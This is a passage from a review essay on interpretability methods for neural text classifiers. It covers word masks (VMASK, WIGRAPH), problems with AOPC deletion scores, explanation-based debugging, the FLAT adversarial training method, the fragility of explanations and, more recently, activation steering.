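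Since each word has a single probability, the masks also show which words matter across a whole dataset. For the LSTM on Yelp, the most important sentiment words, including rare ones such as "funnest" and "craveable", scored above 0.8, while the ten most frequent words stayed at about 0.5, as expected from the entropy term. Across all models and datasets, the correlation between a word's frequency and its importance was close to zero, so words did not score highly simply because they were common.

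These global scores also identified words that the classifiers relied on. Given only the two highest-scoring words of each text, the masked CNN and LSTM repeated their original predictions about 80% of the time, even on the long IMDB reviews. BERT needed more words, which fits its greater use of context.

### Letting the words interact

A single probability per word cannot reflect context: "good" gets the same gate in "not good" as in "very good". Sekhon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer*, tried to fix this with a layer called WIGRAPH, which learns how likely each pair of words in the vocabulary is to be linked. It then adds to each word's embedding a transformed average of the embeddings linked to it:

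$$\mathbf{e}'_i=\mathbf{x}_i+\sigma\Bigl(\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\mathbf{x}_j\Bigr)$$

$N(i)$ is the set of words in the text linked to word $i$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The training goal resembles VMASK's, but it uses the entropy of the links instead of that of the gates and adds a penalty that keeps links sparse. In one review, the layer linked "good" to "not", so the classifier received the two words already combined.

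The authors tested an LSTM, BERT and two BERT variants, RoBERTa and distilBERT, on six datasets. WIGRAPH improved accuracy in 22 of the 24 combinations, although they reported whichever of two versions did better. With LIME, it had the highest AOPC in 20 of the 24 (21 according to the paper's text). The LSTM comparisons may not be fair, because the scores for the plain and VMASK models are identical to those from 2020. Chen and Ji deleted five words then, while the method described in the new paper deletes up to ten.

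In the same table, adding VMASK to RoBERTa and distilBERT lowered the LIME-based score in 11 of 12 cases. On distilBERT, it also reduced accuracy on four of the six datasets. The gains from 2020 may therefore depend on the model, or on how carefully the authors tuned it.

### What a higher deletion score means

A more serious problem with this evidence is that the tests compare different classifiers using the same explanation method, and a classifier can affect its own score. The tests of HEDGE did not have this problem because they compared explanation methods on the same classifier.

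Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two linear models:

$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4$$

$$f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

Each $x$ is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is removed. With all four features present, both models output 1. Each model's coefficients are a perfectly faithful explanation of it, because they are the exact contributions of its features. Removing the features of $f_1$ in order of importance lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$, the output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The model that relies on fewer features gets the higher score, even though both explanations are perfectly faithful.

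VMASK is meant to make classifiers rely on fewer words, which should raise AOPC even if LIME explains the masked classifier no more accurately than the plain one. A more confident classifier could also score higher because its predicted probability has more room to drop when words are removed. Edin and colleagues list both the VMASK and WIGRAPH papers among eleven studies whose comparisons between models may be misleading.

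In real networks the effect can be large. On short Yelp reviews, the highest AOPC that any ranking of words could achieve averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore search for the best and worst possible rankings and rescale the score:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

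Rescaling changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of explanation methods within a model. On AG News, the rank correlation between the raw and rescaled scores was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. On IMDB, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.99, so the raw scores are not always misleading. Edin and colleagues did not rescale the results for VMASK itself, and its advantage might remain after rescaling.

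VMASK may also have the opposite effect, because the classifier sees texts with missing words throughout training. Hase's team found that training on damaged texts made the fall in confidence smaller. But VMASK seldom blocks the most important words, so this effect may be slight.

The other evidence for VMASK doesn't settle whether its explanations are more faithful. The test with two words per text shows that the masked classifiers can classify texts using very few words, but Chen and Ji could compare VMASK only with another masking method, since a plain classifier has no global scores. They also added up each word's LIME scores over the IMDB reviews. The top three words were "live", "butcher" and "thrilling" for plain BERT, and "powerful", "thrilling" and "outstanding" for masked BERT. The second list is more plausible, and if LIME's scores are roughly accurate for both models, masked BERT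 relies on more sensible words.

Together, these results are reasonable evidence that masks can make a classifier rely on fewer, more sensible words without hurting its accuracy. This is useful because a short list of words then covers more of what the classifier used. Edin and colleagues agree that relying on fewer features can be desirable, but recommend measuring it separately, for example by the entropy of the attribution scores.

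### Meaning above the level of words

In *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification*, Yan, He and Gui (2022) object that VMASK explains predictions only through words and ignores how sentences and topics combine into a document's meaning. In one mixed film review, VMASK highlighted both "junk" and "enjoy", which leaves the reader unsure of the overall verdict. Their classifier, HINT, assigns each sentence a topic and a sentiment and groups sentences on similar topics. For that review, HINT showed negative sentences about the acting and script and a positive one about the soundtrack.

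Their experiments also provide an outside test of VMASK. It again raised the accuracy of both an LSTM and BERT on all three datasets, by 0.1 to 0.9 points, but HINT was even more accurate. Three evaluators rated how easily they could predict the label from each explanation, on a scale of 1 to 5. HINT averaged 4.37, VMASK 4.13 and an older attention-based model 3.89.

VMASK did much worse on beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about a beer's look, smell or taste. Only 16% of the words it selected for smell were in the marked sentences, compared with 59% for HINT. Yan and colleagues attribute this to VMASK selecting separate words while HINT selects whole sentences. Another likely reason is that a global mask gives "nice" the same score whether the reviewer is describing the smell or the look.

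HINT requires a purpose-built architecture, however, whereas a developer can add VMASK to an existing classifier.

### From words to neurons

Chen's group at Rice has since extended training for interpretability to the inside of the network. Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *SAFR*, address superposition, in which a single neuron helps to represent several features and is therefore hard to interpret. They keep the VMASK layer to identify important words and add two penalties to the training loss:

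$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{CE}+\lambda_{1}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_i\sqrt{\frac{P_i}{E}}+\lambda_{2}\,\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,(1-I_{ij})$$

$\mathcal L_{CE}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $T$ the number of words and $E$ the size of the embeddings. $P_i$ measures how much word $i$'s representation overlaps with those of the other words, so the first penalty encourages separate representations. The second applies to pairs of words with a high attention weight $A_{ij}$ and is larger when their overlap $I_{ij}$ is small. Related words may therefore share neurons. (The full version averages this over the network's attention heads.)

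The authors then calculate each word's "capacity", the share of its direction in the network's internal space that it has to itself. They delete the 30% of words with the highest capacity and measure the fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 fall | IMDB accuracy | IMDB fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70.21 | 4.00 | 80.14 | 3.54 |
| VMASK layer only | 72.56 | 8.12 | 78.43 | 4.87 |
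| SAFR | 72.96 | 17.21 | 78.45 | 28.48 |

On IMDB, the deletion reduced SAFR's accuracy to 50%, which is no better than guessing, so capacity clearly identifies important words in the SAFR model. But Edin and colleagues' objection to comparing deletion scores between models applies here too. The plain model's training doesn't tie capacity to importance, so its low score may only mean that capacity is the wrong way to explain that model, which LIME might explain well.

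The experiments used a single-layer network without pretrained embeddings, which explains the low accuracy. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested SAFR on larger models and that the field needs more standard measures for this kind of work.

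## Using explanations to find and repair faults

In Chen's papers on debugging, an explanation is a means of finding out what is wrong with a model so that a developer can fix it. None of the papers sets out the reasoning in full, but a reader can reconstruct it as three premises:

1. An explanation shows what the model used to make a prediction.
2. People can judge whether that was a proper basis for the prediction.
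3. Changing what the model uses improves its behaviour on new inputs.

Chen's experiments support the third premise most directly. The first is the most disputed.

### Faults in models trained on few examples

A pretrained model such as BERT can reach a respectable accuracy on a new task after fine-tuning, or further training, on a few labelled examples. In *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022) used explanations to investigate what such a model has learned. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on up to 1% of the training data for sentiment classification, natural language inference and paraphrase detection. They then tested each model on the same dataset and on a second one for the same task. For example, a model trained on inference pairs from SNLI was also tested on pairs from MNLI.

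To measure how far a model favours one label, they defined prediction bias as

$$PB=\left|\frac{T_1-T_2}{T_1+T_2}-\frac{D_1-D_2}{D_1+D_2}\right|$$

$T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of texts to which the model gives its most common and least common labels. $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the numbers of texts that really have those labels. On a balanced dataset, a bias of 1 means the model gives every text the same label. The table shows the results for BERT.

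| Share of training data used | IMDB accuracy (%) | IMDB bias | MNLI accuracy (%) | MNLI bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.73 | 0.97 | 32.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.05% | 60.31 | 0.41 | 37.58 | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | 70.76 | 0.13 | 38.27 | 0.93 |
| 0.5% | 84.71 | 0.05 | 55.37 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 85.46 | 0.05 | 58.81 | 0.34 |

Before fine-tuning, BERT labelled almost every IMDB review positive. This bias may not come from pretraining, because fine-tuning normally adds a final layer with random starting weights, which can easily favour one label. Fine-tuning on just nine reviews (0.05% of the data) more than halved the bias and raised accuracy by ten points.

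To see where the gain came from, the authors computed Shapley values for 1,000 test texts from each dataset and kept the highest-scoring words, ten per text for IMDB. They then measured how strongly each word $e$ was associated with each predicted label $y$:

$$\text{LMI}(e,y)=p(e,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid e)}{p(y)}$$

The probabilities come from counting the top words in all the explanations. After training on nine reviews, the words most associated with "negative" were common words unrelated to sentiment. Words like "bad" and "good" appeared only after training on about ten times as many reviews. Chen and colleagues conclude that good accuracy after training on a few examples can be misleading, and that developers should check what the model relies on.

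However, the measure tends to give common words higher scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the explanations contain 10,000 top words, half of them from negative predictions. "The" appears 240 times for negative predictions and 160 times for positive ones, while "dreadful" appears 20 times, always for negative ones. "The" then scores 0.0044 and "dreadful" only 0.0014. So a list headed by common words doesn't prove that the model ignores sentiment. The later appearance of "bad" and "good" is better evidence of a change, because the measure stayed the same throughout.

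For inference, the models may predict "implies" when the two sentences share many words, but the evidence for this is indirect. The words that mattered for that label were distributed much as they were in the training examples, with a divergence of 0.14 for BERT, compared with about 0.5 for the other two labels. This fits earlier findings about shared words, but statistics on single words can't show that a model is comparing two sentences.

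### Words that lower a model's confidence

Explanations can also show why a model is unsure. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (Chen, Du and Ji, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that correctly labels a review positive, but with only 69% confidence. Removing "dreadful" and "hard", the two words with the lowest attribution scores, raises the confidence to 93%. Most explanations show only the top-scoring words. Chen, Du and Ji propose also showing the lowest-scoring ones, which they call "uncertain words".

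They tested BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews, toxic comments and tweets by US senators. They first calibrated the models so that predictions made with 69% confidence, for example, would be right about 69% of the time. Removing the lowest-scoring words raised average confidence, and Shapley values identified these words better than leave-one-out did. In film reviews, negations such as "not" and "no" were prominent among the lowest-scoring words but not among the important ones.

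In a human evaluation, people guessed the model's label from the important words and judged whether removing the uncertain words would raise the model's confidence. They did better on the second question in nine of twelve comparisons, which the authors take as evidence that people understand these explanations well. But someone who always answered "yes" would probably have done well too, because the method selects words that lower the model's confidence. In a separate vote, 71% of the evaluators wanted to see the uncertain words as well as the important ones.

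A word that lowers a model's confidence is not necessarily evidence of a fault. A review containing "dreadful" may well deserve less confidence, and deleting the word only hides the reason for doubt. A developer can use the method to find such words, but someone still has to decide whether the lower confidence is justified.

### Repairing a classifier with FLAT

Swapping a few words of a review for synonyms can change a neural classifier's prediction. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on both the original and the altered texts with the correct labels.

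Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, argue that a robust model should give the same answer for a text and its altered copy, and for the same reasons. In their example, a classifier correctly labels a positive review and its altered copy, but it relies on "clever" in the original and on "cinema" in the copy. "Cinema" is neutral, so the second label was right by luck. The same classifier also mislabels an altered negative review because of "cinema".

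Their method, feature-level adversarial training or FLAT, adds the word masks from VMASK to the classifier. Each word therefore has a learned importance $\phi$, the probability that its gate is open. FLAT then penalises differences in importance between a word and its substitute:

$$\min\;\mathcal L_{pred}+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{imp},\qquad \mathcal L_{imp}=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{i:\,x_i\neq x'_i}\bigl|\phi_{x_i}-\phi_{x'_i}\bigr|\Bigr]$$

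$$\mathcal L_{pred}=\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(x,y)-\beta H(x)\bigr]+\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(x',y)-\beta H(x')\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is an original text, $x'$ its altered copy and $y$ the correct label. $\ell$ is the classification loss averaged over the random gates, and $H$ is the entropy of the gates. The sum covers only the positions where the attack changed a word. If "fantastic" has an importance of 0.9 and its substitute "marvelous" 0.5, the pair adds 0.4 to $\mathcal L_{imp}$. Training can reduce this difference by raising the importance of "marvelous" or lowering that of "fantastic", but the latter would hurt the predictions. Chen and Ji repeat the attack and the training three to five times, attacking the latest version of the model each time.

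They tested an LSTM, a CNN, BERT and DeBERTa (a newer model based on BERT) on four datasets, using two kinds of attack. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent under one of the attacks. "Ordinary" is short for ordinary adversarial training.

| Dataset | Normal texts: plain | Normal texts: ordinary | Normal texts: FLAT | Attacked texts: plain | Attacked texts: ordinary | Attacked texts: FLAT |
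|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.32 | 91.38 | 91.54 | 4.72 | 5.60 | 12.41 |
| IMDB | 91.71 | 92.50 | 92.78 | 3.84 | 23.28 | 28.35 |
| AG News | 93.59 | 90.30 | 94.07 | 11.84 | 30.67 | 32.29 |
| TREC | 97.40 | 96.00 | 96.20 | 37.60 | 40.00 | 55.00 |

FLAT beat ordinary adversarial training on attacked texts in all 32 combinations of model, dataset and attack, by 0.06 to 38 percentage points. It also did better against six kinds of attack not used in training. Some of these still succeeded almost every time, and one reduced the accuracy of DeBERTa with FLAT to 1.37%.

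FLAT's smaller leads may be due to chance. For the LSTM on SST-2, FLAT scored 17.76% on attacked texts. Removing the penalty on importance differences reduced this to 9.99%, and removing the entropy term as well reduced it to 8.35%. With neither term, the gates stay almost fully open and FLAT is nearly identical to ordinary adversarial training, which scored 12.36%. These two nearly equivalent procedures differed by four points, and 15 of FLAT's 32 leads are no larger than that. However, FLAT led in all 32 comparisons, which is harder to attribute to chance.

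Chen and Ji also compared the model's explanations for each original text and its altered copy. They used integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each word as the input changes gradually from a blank text to the real one. For BERT on AG News, the rank correlation between the two explanations was 0.39 for the plain model, 0.25 after ordinary adversarial training and 0.45 after FLAT. Ordinary adversarial training had made the model more accurate on attacked texts but its explanations less consistent, which supports the claim that a model can give two texts the same label for different reasons.

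FLAT is good evidence that changing which words a model relies on can improve its behaviour. But nobody has to read an explanation during the procedure, so it doesn't test whether people can recognise a bad reason. FLAT also depends on the substitutes being real synonyms. In one of the paper's examples, the attack changes "treat" to "cure" in a sentence praising a film, and there is no reason those two words should matter equally.

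### When the explanation changes but the prediction does not

Chen and Ji left open whether the explanation methods themselves are reliable. Sinha, Chen and colleagues had already raised doubts about this in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021). They searched for small wording changes that kept a classifier's label the same but changed the explanation as much as possible. Sinha had presented the research in a master's thesis of the same title (2021).

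For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on SST-2, changing fewer than 10% of the words reduced the rank correlation between the old and new explanations to 0.65. Changing 40–50% of the words reduced it to 0.31. Random changes of the same kind gave 0.80 and 0.47, so explanations are somewhat unstable even when the changes aren't meant to mislead. Adversarial training didn't solve the problem, as the correlations for a BERT model trained that way were 0.53 and 0.14. These figures are for integrated gradients, but LIME's explanations also changed substantially.

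An explanation that depends so much on wording could easily mislead a developer. However, an unchanged label doesn't mean the model did the same thing both times. In one of the paper's examples, three substitutions didn't change the label "negative" but reduced the model's confidence from 98% to 57%. The model may have used different words the second time, in which case the new explanation could be right.

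Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, compared explanations of the same text from pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers above the pretrained network. The two classifiers agreed on the vast majority of predictions. For texts on which they agreed, the researchers took the top quarter of the words from each explanation and divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined. This overlap averaged 65% for SHAP and 56% for integrated gradients over 16 combinations of model and dataset. For two lists of 20 words, 65% means about 16 shared words.

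They also compared each trained model with an "untrained" one. The name is a little misleading, because they reset only the top layers and kept the rest of the trained network, so some similarity is to be expected. For the simplest gradient method, a trained model's explanations overlapped as much with the untrained model's (69%) as with those of its trained counterpart (68%). For SHAP, the overlap with the untrained model was only 29%, so it passes this test fairly well.

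Zafar and colleagues point out that a review often contains several words of praise, and two models can reach the same label by relying on different ones. Differences between twins therefore don't prove that the explanations are wrong either. But a fault found in one copy may be absent from the next, so a developer who retrains a model has to inspect it again.

Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to establish whether the model or the explanation method causes the instability. They added random noise either to the word embeddings, which affects the model, or to the output probabilities, which affects only the explanation method. For label $k$, the noisy output is

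$$\tilde P_k=\frac{P_k+\varepsilon_k}{\sum_i(P_i+\varepsilon_i)}$$

Noise in the embeddings changed the ranking of words considerably, but noise in the output didn't change it at all for LIME, Kernel SHAP or sampled Shapley values. The authors conclude that the model is probably the main source of unstable explanations.

The second result may follow from the design of the test. LIME and Shapley values depend on how the output differs between altered copies of a text. If every copy receives the same noise $\varepsilon_k$, every probability shifts by the same amount and is then divided by the same number, so the ranking of words can't change as long as that number is positive. The formula doesn't vary the noise between copies, and the rankings stayed the same even when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range of a probability. Separate noise for each copy would almost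 certainly have disrupted the rankings.

Tang and colleagues have better evidence for LIME. They calculated the condition number of its linear equations, which limits how much a small error in the outputs can grow in the scores. In 500 simulations with 20-word texts, it was always between 5 and 7, well below their warning level of 30, so LIME's arithmetic is fairly stable. The simulations don't show whether a new random set of copies would give the same explanation.

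A developer needs to know whether the model or the explanation method caused the change. If the model relies on different words when a synonym appears, the changed explanation reveals the kind of fault that FLAT is meant to repair, but there may be nothing to repair if the method is at fault. Researchers have not settled the matter. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, still lists failed sanity checks and disputes over robustness among the field's basic problems, and argues that explanations need a causal model of the system.

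### Whether this research changes models

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, studied whether research on interpretability and analysis influences how people build language models. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers and surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom worked on other topics. Of those working on other topics, 60% said that interpretability research had given them ideas. Most respondents thought that the previous five years' progress would have been possible without it, but slower.

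The study's analysis also covered 456 papers from outside the subfield that drew heavily on its ten most cited works. Over a third of them proposed new methods, so the research leads to changes in models. Its influence on the most prominent work is weaker. Of the 50 most cited papers outside the subfield, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper. In the survey, 31% of respondents said that interpretability research was unimportant for engineering large language models.

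These figures are only loosely relevant to Chen's approach because the paper defines the subfield broadly. For example, the subfield includes datasets for measuring stereotypes, which inspired methods for reducing bias. Such a dataset can reveal a fault without explaining any individual prediction.

### Chen's later work

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which Chen co-wrote with 48 others, is much more sceptical. It argues that post-hoc explanations are a poor way to earn users' trust, because explanations detailed enough to be faithful are too complicated for most users, while those simple enough to understand leave out or misrepresent what the model does. It cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help the clinicians notice the bias.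 The paper favours having experts verify a system's outputs instead, much as doctors relied on clinical trials of acetaminophen without fully understanding how it works.

The paper also gives a reason to doubt that people can recognise a bad basis for a prediction. A model that predicts loan defaults might use age only to remove age-related variation from another, more informative variable. A faithful explanation would list age, and someone who knew that age itself doesn't predict default would mistake its use for a fault.

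Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools help developers debug models. The paper is therefore compatible with Chen's earlier work on repair, but less so with the idea that explanations should also inform users. For instance, 71% of evaluators wanted to see uncertain words, but this doesn't mean the words improved their judgement. Because the paper has so many authors, it is only rough evidence of Chen's own views.

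Chen's group has meanwhile begun work on activation steering, which alters a language model's internal activations while it runs. *Spherical Steering* (2026), by Zejia You, Chunyuan Deng and Chen, proposes one form of it, and *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) presents steering as an alternative to fine-tuning. The standard method adds a fixed vector to the activation, which can change the activation's length as well as its direction. For example, adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to an activation of length 5 gives one of length 7.1.

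Spherical steering rotates the activation instead, so its length stays at 5. *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes the target direction as the difference between the average activations for positive and negative examples of some behaviour. The method rotates the current activation towards the target only if it is closer to the opposite direction by a large enough margin.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested the idea behind such methods on seven language models. It found that direction carries most of the information about a concept, which supports rotation, but that length still affects how stable the steering is and what else it changes.

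Steering also raises the question of whether a developer needs an accurate explanation to make a repair. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds that the directions that best reveal a concept in a model's activations differ from those that best change its behaviour. They also differed under rotation where that comparison was possible. A successful intervention doesn't show that anyone has understood the model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) warns that different internal changes can produce the same behaviour, so a steering vector that works may create a state that the model never uses by itself.
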